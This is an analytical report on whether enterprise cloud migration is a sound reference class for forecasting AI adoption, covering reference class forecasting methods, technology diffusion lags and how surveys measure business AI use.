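# Enterprise cloud migration as a reference class for forecasting AI adoption

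## Cloud migration, enterprise AI and the case for comparing them

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the internet, usually paying by use. Firms and governments have spent about fifteen years moving their computing from their own machines to these services. People forecasting how fast organisations will adopt artificial intelligence often start from this record because it is recent and many of the buyers and sellers are the same. How good a guide it is depends partly on what companies did when they moved to the cloud.

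### What moving to the cloud involved

A company that runs its computing on-premises uses machines that it owns or controls. It buys servers, houses them, and pays staff to repair and replace them. The servers run workloads. A workload is one application or computing job, with its data, that the company can move as a unit, such as the payroll system or the program that handles insurance claims.

The standard definition of cloud computing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) requires that customers can order capacity without dealing with the provider's staff, that they reach it over a network, that the provider pools its machines among many customers, that capacity grows and shrinks with demand, and that use is metered. It classifies services by how much the customer still has to run. Customers who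 rent infrastructure get processing, storage and networks, and manage the operating system and everything above it. Customers who rent a platform supply only their application, and the provider runs the operating system too. Customers who rent software use a finished program, such as web-based email, in a browser and control little beyond a few settings. The definition also covers "private" clouds, which serve one organisation and may stand on its own premises, so a firm could meet it without renting anything from a provider such as Amazon. The comparison with AI concerns public clouds, which firms rent.

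A business founded after these services appeared could build on them from the start. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, calls this a greenfield strategy, and calls designing around a firm's existing systems a brownfield strategy. Cloud migration, which means moving existing workloads from on-premises systems to a cloud provider, is brownfield work and is much harder.

AWS's *Definitions* divide cloud migration into three phases that overlap in practice. The firm first assesses how ready it is and what it hopes to gain. It then runs what amounts to a pilot while it trains staff and builds a base environment. Finally, it moves its applications one after another, deciding separately how to handle each. The glossary AWS publishes for its customers repeatedly uses the example of an Oracle database on a company's own server. The company can copy the database unchanged onto a rented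 server ("lift and shift"), move it to a version of Oracle that Amazon manages, which takes some adjustment, or rebuild the application around a different database designed for the cloud. It can also buy a replacement as rented software, leave the system where it is, or switch it off.

Switching over a busy system requires care. In one common method, the old database keeps handling every transaction while software copies each change to the new one. The firm switches its applications to the new database only when the two match. A team then monitors the new system, typically for one to four days.

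Rebuilding a program makes the fullest use of the cloud, but AWS's *About the migration strategies* advises against it in large migrations because it is the most complex route, and suggests moving programs first and modernising them later. A firm can therefore finish its migration and still be running the same twenty-year-old program on a cloud provider's servers. Counting that firm as a cloud adopter is correct, but the change it has made is fairly modest.

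### A short chronology

Rented software came before rented servers. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, dates the rental model to its own founding in 1999 and estimates that cloud computing then took about a decade to gain mainstream acceptance.

Amazon began selling cloud services on 14 March 2006 with S3, which stores data over the internet. S3 first cost 15 cents per gigabyte and now costs slightly over 2 cents, according to AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026). EC2, which rents out servers, followed in August 2006 as a test version, with one type of machine in one US region, billed by the hour. It went into full production in 2008. According to AWS's *Happy 20th Birthday, Amazon EC2* (2026), Amazon added lasting disk storage in 2008 and automatic scaling and isolated private networks in 2009, all features that larger firms would want.

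The cloud business was still small in 2010. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud company Box, recalls in Horses for Sources' *Stop treating enterprise AI like a Silicon Valley startup* that AWS had $500 million in revenue that year, Microsoft had just launched Azure and Google had barely launched its cloud. At AWS's ten-year mark, Fortune (2016) found devoted customers who worried in private about Amazon's dominance. Some bought a lot of its basic storage and servers but avoided its databases because they feared they could never leave. By the last quarter of 2025, AWS had annualized revenue of $142 billion and was growing 24% a year.

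These dates make it hard to say that cloud "took ten years". A decade counted from Salesforce's start ends around 2009, when rented infrastructure had hardly begun to sell. Counting from 2006 gives a different curve, and tracking the migration of old systems gives a third.

### Three forms of AI at work

People who compare AI with cloud mostly mean generative AI, models that produce text, code or images. These models spread through offices after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies use them in three forms.

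Assistants are the simplest form of enterprise AI. An employee types a question or pastes in a document and gets back a draft or summary. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy and administer centrally, and found that the most common uses were writing, communication and synthesizing information. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. Output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about half of that growth came from firms that were already customers. Deployment continued after firms signed the contract, as earlier research on general-purpose technologies had also found.

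The second form is a model built into other software. A firm's programmers can send text to a model through an API, which lets one program call another, and use the answer in their own product. A supplier can also add a model to software the firm already has, as Salesforce did when it built its Agentforce system into its whole product range. Anthropic, which sells models in this way, attributes the speed of AI's adoption partly to its "deployability on existing digital infrastructure", along with its usefulness and the fact that people can use it by typing or speaking (*Anthropic Economic Index report*, 2025). Much of that infrastructure is the cloud, so AI adoption builds on cloud migration and the two cases are not independent.

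The third form is the AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools, with limited human direction. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which an agent receives a goal instead of a list of instructions, picks its own tools, tracks its progress, and delivers finished work without human intervention. That last condition would exclude a system that prepares an insurance payment and waits for a clerk to approve it, though AWS would still call that system an agent. Products also vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 of them: 12 chat applications with tools attached, such as Claude Code; 5 that operate a browser or a computer; and 13 platforms for automating business processes, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio.

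Agents are also the most unevenly adopted form of AI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used it in the previous 28 days, while almost everyone at OpenAI used it every week.

The distinction between greenfield and brownfield also applies to enterprise AI. A firm can hand out an assistant without moving anything, much as a new company can open a cloud account. An agent that settles claims needs access to the claims system, the policy records and the payments system, some of them decades old. Someone must also define its permissions and put its data in order. That work is much closer to a migration, so records of how long migrations took should be more useful for forecasting the adoption of agents than of assistants.

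### Who makes the comparison, and what they sell

Nearly every published version of the comparison comes from somebody with a product or a service on one side of it.

Jonathan LaCour, chief technology officer of the cloud services firm Mission, gives the fullest statement of the view that AI will follow cloud's path. In RTInsights' *History Repeats* (2025), he recalls that many IT departments distrusted the cloud and banned it, that engineers tired of waiting for servers used Amazon's anyway (shadow IT), and that managers eventually gave in and wrote policies. He sees the same order in generative AI, with resistance followed by unofficial use and then governance from the top. Sanjay Dandeker of the consultancy Cortex Reply covers the later stages in *What the cloud adoption journey can teach about scaling AI* (2026). He argues that companies ran pilots in 2024 and 2025 and must now lay foundations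 in security, skills and governance (work his firm advises on) before they can scale AI, as they did with cloud.

Others expect AI to follow the same path faster. LaCour, in *How GenAI's Adoption Journey Is Mirroring Cloud Computing's Earlier Path*, expects this because firms remember the cloud transition and write their rules sooner. Integrity360, a security services firm, and Ensono, an IT services firm, both describe a familiar course, but faster and with more at stake. Salesforce puts the usual adoption curve at five to ten years and thinks enterprise AI can beat it if companies change how they work. These expectations may be right, but LaCour and the service firms describe only the order of the stages. They don't measure how long either technology spent in each one, which a forecast also needs.

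According to Amazon's summary of his 2026 letter to shareholders, chief executive Andy Jassy notes that AWS had annualised revenue of $58 million three years after its launch. Amazon's AI business passed $15 billion at the same age, nearly 260 times as much. The ratio is probably less informative than it looks, because it partly reflects Amazon's head start. By 2026 the company was selling AI to millions of existing cloud customers, whereas in 2009 it was a retailer selling an unfamiliar service. Amazon also profits from both technologies.

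The sharpest dissent on speed comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Its article *The Traditional Technology Adoption Curve Doesn’t Work for AI* (2025) compares decades of progress in medical imaging with AI models that improve every three to six months. This comparison measures how fast products improve rather than how fast hospitals or banks start using them. The article also lists reasons staff hold back, including lack of trust, missing skills and fatigue with change.

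Levie separates companies' appetite for AI from their progress with it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Aaron Levie, CEO of Box, on Box AI*, he contrasts large companies' enthusiasm for AI with their early reluctance about cloud. Yet he expects them to adopt AI slowly. *Tech is in turmoil—but the rest of corporate America isn’t* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, reports on a podcast in which he said that outside the technology industry workers are less technical, data is scattered and systems are old. On the same podcast Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, described any large or long-established company as a mass of things that still need to be integrated, and added that "AI actually doesn't help to integrate anything". Both men have a commercial interest in the subject. Box stores companies' documents in the cloud and sells AI on top, so it earns money from solving the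 problem of untidy data. Sinofsky is a board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which hosts the podcast and invests in AI companies.

Cloud and AI can also be compared by how organisations behave, rather than by the technology. *Clouds, Machines, and Mirage ROI*, an essay on a personal blog with no declared vendor behind it, treats cloud as a change in how firms obtain computing and AI as a change in what work is possible at all. It argues that executives behave the same way in both cases, buying because competitors are buying and keeping failing projects alive because they have already spent the money and staked their reputations. The hosts of The Enterprise AI Show, a long-running industry podcast with technology sponsors, also look at why companies adopt, but see less urgency. In *Vitamins vs. Pain Killers vs. Whippets* they argue that companies migrated when something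 forced them to, such as the sale of the building that housed their servers, and that AI mostly lacks such a deadline. An earlier episode, The Reasoning Show's *Will Enterprise AI adoption patterns follow Enterprise Cloud adoption?*, says cloud adoption began with unofficial use, followed by short-term projects and experiments, then official "Cloud First" programmes, and finally the difficult systems.

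### The argument in four premises

A forecaster who applies a timeline from cloud migration to AI adoption has to make four assumptions, which few of these authors spell out.

1. Cloud and AI belong to one reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to a new one that their outcomes help to predict it.
2. Surveys and statistics measure the adoption of both in the same way.
3. The things that slowed cloud (cost, lock-in to a supplier, security and regulation) will slow AI by a similar amount.
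4. Nothing particular to AI changes the pace much.

The essay on executives' behaviour supports the first premise only in part. Cloud remains a useful precedent, despite the differences in technology, if committees, budgets and fear of blame set the pace of adoption, but not if the technology itself does. The second premise also matters, because a company can count as an "adopter" either for giving a few employees an AI assistant or for moving its payroll system to the cloud.

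Levie and Sinofsky partly support the third premise. They show that old systems and scattered data also obstruct AI adoption. They don't show that the delay will be as long, and the forecast depends on AI being delayed by "a similar amount".

Jassy rejects the fourth premise outright, and his company, Amazon, sells an agent called Transform that carries out software migrations. If such agents work well on old systems, AI will shorten some of the labour that slowed cloud adoption, and Sinofsky's remark about integration will turn out to be wrong. If they don't, AI adopters will face roughly the same obstacles that cloud adopters did.

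## Reference class forecasting and what cloud can be a reference class for

Reference class forecasting has a fairly exact procedure, but most people who put cloud and AI in one reference class skip it. The method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied the mistakes people make when they predict uncertain quantities.

### Forecasting from similar past cases

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) divides what a forecaster knows into singular information, the facts about the case at hand, and distributional information, the outcomes of similar cases. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional information.

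People rely on singular information, the details of the case at hand, even when they have little of it, and this makes their plans too optimistic. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each of these problems is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. With ten independent problems, each with a 5% chance, it is about 40%. Kahneman and Tversky called the resulting error the planning fallacy. They advised planners to ask how long such projects usually take instead of imagining how a particular plan might fail. Later writers call this the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the plan the inside view.

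Kahneman had made the mistake himself. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how he joined a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel, whose members each estimated how long the work would take. Their estimates ran from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. He hadn't thought to use that history before, but he recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly weaker than most. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools made little use of the result.

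Kahneman and Tversky didn't want forecasters to ignore the case at hand altogether. They proposed starting from the average of the reference class and moving towards the expert's own estimate, by an amount that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes:

forecast = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and past results, from 0 (estimates are worthless) to 1 (estimates are perfect). Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. If the publisher picks the better seller of any two manuscripts 80% of the time, r is about 0.6. The forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

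A forecaster who works this way will almost never predict an outcome more extreme than anything in the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, arguing that anyone who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will also mistake many ordinary cases for exceptional ones. Their argument works well for a publisher with hundreds of books but is weaker for someone making a single forecast about a technology that may be exceptional.

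### Turning past overruns into a budget

In Flyvbjerg's three-step version of the method, the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi did this for the UK Department for Transport, which adopted the method in 2004.

Suppose a team estimates that a planned motorway will cost £100 million. Flyvbjerg's reference class for roads contains 172 completed projects. The forecaster calculates each project's cost overrun, which is actual cost minus budgeted cost as a share of the budget, and ranks the projects by overrun. Half of them overran by 15% or less, 80% by 32% or less, and 90% by 45% or less. The sponsor decides how much risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable and raises the estimate accordingly, so accepting a 20% risk would mean budgeting £132 million.

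| Accepted chance of exceeding the budget | Increase | Final budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | £115 million |
| 20% | 32% | £132 million |
| 10% | 45% | £145 million |

Each percentage point of overrun risk costs more to remove as the risk falls. Cutting the risk from 50% to 20% adds £17 million to the budget, and cutting it to 10% adds another £13 million. A ministry that builds dozens of roads can budget at the 50% level, because savings on some roads pay for overruns on others. An organisation with one project and no further money should use the 80% or 90% level. By the same logic, a large bank with a hundred AI projects can budget at a lower level than a small insurer with one.

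For IT projects, Flyvbjerg could give only a range of increases, from 10% to 200%, without a distribution, so a software manager reading his paper in 2006 could not have filled in the table above.

Managers usually believe that their project is better than the average of its class. Flyvbjerg would let them use a smaller increase only if they had evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) also warns that adjusting without objective evidence can let the optimism back in. The tram was the first recorded use of the British figures. The promoters of its second line put the cost at about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for contingencies and optimism. In 2004, Ove Arup engineers reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament applied the rail figures to the same base cost and got £357 million for a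 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They found little justification for a smaller increase.

People who expect AI to follow cloud's path but faster are applying a discount to cloud's timeline. Until somebody measures how much time firms save by having already moved to the cloud, forecasters have no good basis for choosing the size of that discount.

Flyvbjerg thinks reference class forecasting works well when planners make innocent mistakes but poorly when they distort their figures to win approval, because those planners don't want a better forecast. He proposes that independent bodies review the estimates and penalise people who repeatedly mislead. Nobody reviews forecasts of AI adoption in this way, and many come from companies that sell AI.

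### One case, many classes

Flyvbjerg lists guided buses on wheels under roads and guided buses on tracks under rail. For a 20% risk of exceeding the budget, a £100 million scheme would need a budget of £132 million using the road figures and £157 million using the rail figures. A town planning a guided bus could reasonably argue for either budget.

A case belongs to many classes at once, and the classes give different answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher forecasting a novel's sales could compare it with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. Hardcover novels give the best estimate of how sales vary, but may include books too unlike the new one. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new book's sales could easily fall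 outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky thought books on the same topic might be the best choice for the novel, but gave no general rule.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects more accounts of probability than many people think. It affects those that define probability as frequency, but also others, including some that treat it as a degree of belief. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The guided bus then has one chance of overrunning given that it is a road scheme and another given that it is a rail scheme. Both may be correct, and there is no unconditional chance. Hájek concedes that this does not solve the practical half of the problem, because the town still has to decide which number to act on.

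Forecasts of AI's spread have the same problem. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares how many years several technologies took to spread. Between 39% and 45% of adults were using generative AI in its fifth and sixth years. Home internet access reached that share of households in year five, PC ownership in year 22, and electric service in year 26. By this measure, AI is spreading about as fast as the internet did and about four times as fast as the PC. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, however, the internet took about five years to reach a level that AI reached in two. Part of the gap probably comes from the starting date, since two years fits a count from ChatGPT's release and five or six years implies a start around 2020.

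People who forecast the arrival of very capable AI have argued about reference classes for years. In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated when computers might match humans at virtually any cognitive task, using a simple statistical model whose inputs he chose partly from reference classes of past technological developments. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, approves of work like Davidson's, which has a stated class and a dataset. He objects that other people use "outside view" loosely, to mean extending a trend, deferring to experts, distrusting anything that sounds strange, or plain intuition. By his rough guess, only about a fifth of the uses he found involved a reference class, and the rest benefited from the method's good reputation without using it.

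A recent example supports him. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* allows for late dates partly to leave room for what it calls the "Outside View argument", meaning that some smart people disagree with its author. That may be a good reason to widen a forecast, but it doesn't use a class of past cases.

Kokotajlo wants people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using. One such method is analogy, which he describes as a reference class with lower standards, where the sample can be small and the similarities weaker. He doesn't dismiss analogy, but he wants forecasters to admit when they are using it.

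An analogy also doesn't show how a difference between the cases should change the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under the researchers' direction, lists the speed of AI's spread among the main points on which forecasters disagree. Some forecasters cite electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Others reply that AI, unlike electricity, may be able to remove the obstacles to its own deployment.

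### Thousands of migrations, one diffusion

Whether cloud is a reference class or an analogy depends on the question. Cloud offers far more evidence to a manager asking how late and how far over budget the firm's AI project will run than to an economist or a government asking how many years AI will take to spread through the economy.

Thousands of firms have moved workloads to the cloud, and each project had a budget, a schedule and a result, so these migrations form a reference class in Flyvbjerg's sense. Connecting an AI agent to a claims system costs a different amount from copying a database, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost, because overruns reflect how realistic the planners were, and planners everywhere make similar mistakes. A manager forecasting percentage budget overruns can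 therefore put migrations and AI integrations in one class with some confidence. Projects that only give employees an AI assistant probably belong in a different class.

Thousands of cases are useful for forecasting only if there is data on them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as "both art and science" and collecting good projects with valid data as the hardest and slowest part of the work. Road projects have public budgets and accounts, but most cloud migrations happen inside private companies, which have little reason to publish their overruns. Cloud providers, meanwhile, like to publish their customers' successes. A class built from those success stories would leave out abandoned migrations, the equivalent of the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up.

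*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the reference class problem small when someone makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. A consultancy that forecasts 500 AI projects can check its forecasts against the results and see whether it grouped the projects badly. Nobody can do this for AI's spread through the economy, because it will happen only once.

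Cloud also spread through the economy only once. Its adoption curves for separate countries and industries are not independent evidence, because firms in Germany and Canada, for example, bought from the same few American providers in the same years and benefited from the same price cuts. Dozens of these curves can show how countries differ in adopting cloud, but not how far a different technology might depart from it.

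Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasts were "essentially unique", with little or no data on how similar cases turned out, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. In some cases, they suggested using a broader class instead. To predict England's share of a future market in personalised urban transport, a forecaster could ask what share England was likely to have across advanced technologies in general, and where transport would fall among them. The equivalent for AI is to ask how long technologies in general have taken to spread, and economists have data on that going back two centuries.

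### Cloud among other technologies

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that a technology arrived in a country an average of 45 years after its invention. They call this delay the adoption lag, and they infer the arrival date from the shape of the country's later growth in use. Steam and motor ships date from 1788, and they estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, a lag of 25 years, and Nigeria in 1959. Most forecasters of AI adoption want to know how long it takes for some share of firms to adopt, which the adoption lag does not measure.

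Adoption lags also vary widely around the average. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn put the mean lag at 47 years, the median at 35 and the standard deviation at 39. Newer technologies had shorter lags, by 4.3 years on average for each decade later they were invented. This trend was about as strong before 1950 as after it, so it began long before computers.

They also measured where the variation comes from. Differences between technologies account for 54% of it and differences between countries for 18%. Another 11% is shared between the two, and neither explains the remaining 17%. A forecaster therefore mostly needs to learn how one technology differs from another, and records of cloud adoption, even from many countries, contain almost no information about that.

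Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, have since extended the list in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, which covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. A tenth of the estimates are 7 years or less and a tenth are 81 years or more. The list does not include cloud. The closest technologies on it are the personal computer, with an average lag of 14 years, and the internet, with 6.

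In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) searched patents, job advertisements and companies' earnings calls for phrases linked to new technologies and tracked where the related jobs appeared. Of the most economically important technologies, 56% came from Silicon Valley and the US Northeast Corridor. Hiring then spread to other places over about 50 years. It also shifted from highly skilled to less skilled people, but the most skilled jobs stayed near where the technology originated for decades.

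Fifty years is close to Comin and Hobijn's 45, but neither figure is evidence for the other. Kalyani and colleagues measured where people work on a technology, and a hospital can rent servers from Amazon without a cloud engineer living nearby. Their result is more relevant to AI agents. If the people who can connect an agent to an old claims system stay clustered in a few cities, firms elsewhere may wait for them or pay more.

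The averages that Fink and colleagues report allow a rough check of whether a forecaster should trust this wide class or the one technology that looks most like AI. For four later technologies, the table compares the actual lag with two forecasts, one using the lag of the closest earlier technology and the other using the plain average lag of all the technologies on their list that were invented earlier.

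| Technology | Actual average lag (years) | Closest earlier technology | Average of all earlier technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 37 | 39 (cars) | 50 |
| Wind power | 23 | 56 (solar power) | 47 |
| Internet | 6 | 14 (personal computers) | 46 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2 | 7 (3G) | 42 |

The closest technology gives a better forecast than the average of all technologies in three rows out of four. The exception is wind power, where solar looks like the obvious comparison but gives a badly wrong forecast, slightly worse than the average. Every forecast in the table predicts slower adoption than happened, as we would expect from the long trend towards faster adoption.

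The four hand-picked rows are only an illustration, and they make the closest case look better than it should, because the right comparison is easy to pick afterwards. A forecaster in 1983 could not yet have known how long PCs would take to spread. The 4G figure measures how much of the population a network covers, which depends on a few phone companies building masts, so it is a poor guide to how fast thousands of firms change their work. Every column is also biased because Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries adopted widely. The class excludes inventions that failed, so any forecast drawn from it assumes success.

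Even so, the check suggests using a close case such as cloud for the middle of the forecast and the wide class for the margin of error. In Kahneman and Tversky's formula, the range for a single case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class, where r is the correlation between forecasts and results. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, and a correlation of 0.8, which would be very good for a technology forecast, still leaves it 60% as wide. The middle 80% of Fink and colleagues' lags covers 74 years, so even a correlation of 0.8 leaves a range of about 44 years. The formula assumes a symmetrical distribution, which these lags don't have, and a class limited to digital technologies would have a narrower range. But a forecast of five to ten years for AI is far too narrow to base on cloud alone.

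## What counts as adoption

Cloud can serve as the closest earlier case for AI only if "adoption" means the same thing for both, and surveys count even limited use as adoption. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, counts a firm that only pays for web-based email as a cloud user, just as it counts an airline that runs its bookings on rented servers.

Forecasters use "adoption" for at least four quantities. The adoption rate is the share of firms that report any use of a technology. Breadth is the number of business functions, such as marketing or accounting, in which a firm uses it. Intensity of use is how much of the firm's work or computing runs on it. Critical use means that the firm relies on it for an operation whose failure would seriously harm the firm, its customers or the public. A firm can become an adopter by buying one subscription and then make little progress on breadth, intensity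 or critical use for years.

### Cloud use in Europe

In 2025, 52.7% of EU firms paid for some cloud service, according to *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* (EUbusiness, 2026). The article also reports that "most EU enterprises" used paid cloud services for email, and gives the figure as 85.2%. That figure must be a share of the firms that pay for cloud services, since only 52.7% of all firms do. The share of all firms that paid for cloud email is therefore about 45%.

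| Cloud service bought, 2025 | Share of paying firms | Share of all EU firms |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 85.2% | 45% |
| Office software | 71.7% | 38% |
| Finance or accounting software | 58.2% | 31% |
| Hosting for the firm's database | 45.5% | 24% |
| Software for core business records (ERP) | 30.1% | 16% |
| Computing power for the firm's own software | 28.2% | 15% |
| Platforms for developing and testing applications | 26.1% | 14% |

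Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software keeps a firm's orders, stock, purchases and accounts in one system. Moving ERP software, or programs the firm wrote itself, to the cloud is closer to what most people picture as "cloud migration" than opening an email account is. Only about one EU firm in six or seven buys either service. But the average firm that pays for cloud services buys about five of the ten in Eurostat's breakdown, based on the sum of the shares for each service.

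Adoption of popular cloud services is a poor guide to adoption of demanding ones, as Ireland shows. According to *Cloud Computing*, a release from Ireland's Central Statistics Office, 64.2% of all Irish firms bought cloud email in 2025, about 19 percentage points above the EU share. For cloud ERP, the figure was 16.6%, less than one point above the EU share.

The 16% figure understates migration among firms that use ERP software, because some firms have none to move. Eurostat figures in Politis' *Cyprus Close to EU Average in E-Business App Use* put ERP use, cloud-based or not, at 41% of small EU firms and 89% of large ones. About 53% of all firms use ERP, customer-management or data-analysis software, so the share with ERP must lie between the small-firm rate of 41% and 53%. That means between 30% and 39% of firms with ERP rent it from the cloud, which is a fair amount of migration but still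 well below the headline rate.

Eurostat's cloud figures also cover only firms with at least ten employees and count only services that firms pay for, according to Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in enterprises*. They leave out the financial sector, according to the notes in AllThatStats' *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise*, even though banks and insurers run many of the operations that matter most here. They don't separate firms that started in the cloud from firms that migrated.

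Data on how intensively firms use the cloud are harder to find. Eurostat records whether a firm buys computing power, so a firm with one rented test server gives the same answer as a firm that has closed its last data centre. But the US Census Bureau, in its 2018 Annual Business Survey, asked how intensively firms used cloud computing in nine functions, including security and customer management. Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* that big annual surveys have room for such questions, but their data take longer to collect and publish.

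Commercial estimates of the share of workloads or IT spending in the cloud come out faster, but the companies that make them usually have a stake in the answer. A cloud provider addressing investors gains from a low estimate, which implies plenty of business still to win, while a consultancy that sells migrations gains from a high one, because clients who think they are late tend to hurry. Providers' revenue, such as AWS's $142 billion a year, can't be turned into a share without a figure for customers' total spending on computing.

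### Four surveys, four answers

Surveys give different AI adoption rates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares four results from three American surveys, all produced within weeks of each other at the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Firms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
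| Real-Time Population Survey | Individual workers | Generative AI at work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed, Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives, with firms weighted by employment | Large language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed, Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives, with firms weighted by employment | Any AI technology on a list | 78% |

Weighting by employment means that a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as a firm with ten. Suppose an economy has nine firms with ten workers each and one firm with 910, and only the largest uses AI. The adoption rate is 10% if each firm counts once and 91% if each worker does. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they are also the heaviest users of AI.

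Allen thinks the biggest source of the differences is which firms each survey samples and whether it counts firms or workers. Later Census data allow a rough test. The Census Bureau added an AI supplement to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on the results, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting therefore closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%, so most of the gap must come from something other than weighting.

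Much of the gap between the Census Bureau's figure and the executives' figure probably comes from the questions. The Census Bureau asks a single yes-or-no question about AI use in the past two weeks. Executives get a list that includes text generation, visual content, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and a firm counts as a user if they tick any item. A manager whose accounting package uses machine learning to catch duplicate invoices might well tick an item on the list and still answer "no" to the Census. Counting only language models lowers the executives' figure from 78% to 54%.

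Surveys also differ in who answers them. About 10% of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Executives are more likely to know, but Allen points out that they may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, which would raise reported adoption.

In the worker survey, 41% say they use generative AI, but the firms that report using AI employ only 32% of workers. The first share should not exceed the second, because anyone who uses AI at work is employed somewhere that AI is in use. The Census survey leaves out government employers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. According to the supplement, staff use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, which employ 41% of workers, while only 18% of firms report using it in a business function. A better explanation is that some firms apparently don't count an employee's use of a chatbot as the firm's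 own.

Allen doubts that unofficial use still explains much, because executives report such high rates. That argument works for the executives' survey but, on this evidence, not for the Census. Europe has a milder version of the same pattern. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compared interviews with workers in each sector and country with IT managers' reports to Eurostat. In a few cases, it found high use among workers but only modest use reported by firms.

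Allen advises picking the survey that fits the question. The Census figure is best for the share of businesses that use AI, and the workers' survey for the share of the labour force using generative AI at work. The executives' survey gives a good upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

Some widely quoted figures are higher still, including two discussed in *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). In a survey by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises firms on AI, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, a payments company, found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its data paid for AI in September 2026. Ramp's measure records actual purchases, but it covers only Ramp's own customers and misses free tools. Benaich,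 an investor, warns against averaging such figures.

### How deep the use of AI goes

The supplement is the best evidence on how broadly firms use AI. It drew about 117,000 responses, though only around one in ten firms that received it replied. It covered 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer. About 8% of all American firms used AI in four or more. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%), and IT (41%).

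Workers use AI for an equally narrow range of tasks. In 65% of cases, firms used it for three tasks or fewer, usually writing and editing, searching for information, or analysing documents. Two-thirds of users used AI only to help people with tasks, not to take any over, and only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026) gives the clearest contrast between adoption and intensity. It surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, mostly through panels run by central banks, which verify respondents' identities and don't pay them. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used some form of AI, from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Allen also reports the American figure, but reads it as the share of workers whose employers use AI rather than the share of firms, because the survey weights firms by employment.

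The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4% of a 40-hour week. About 28% didn't use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. These figures cover only the executives' own use, not use across their firms, but a separate survey of American employees found a similar average of 1.8 hours. Allen similarly reports that 41% of workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% used it every day. About nine in ten executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

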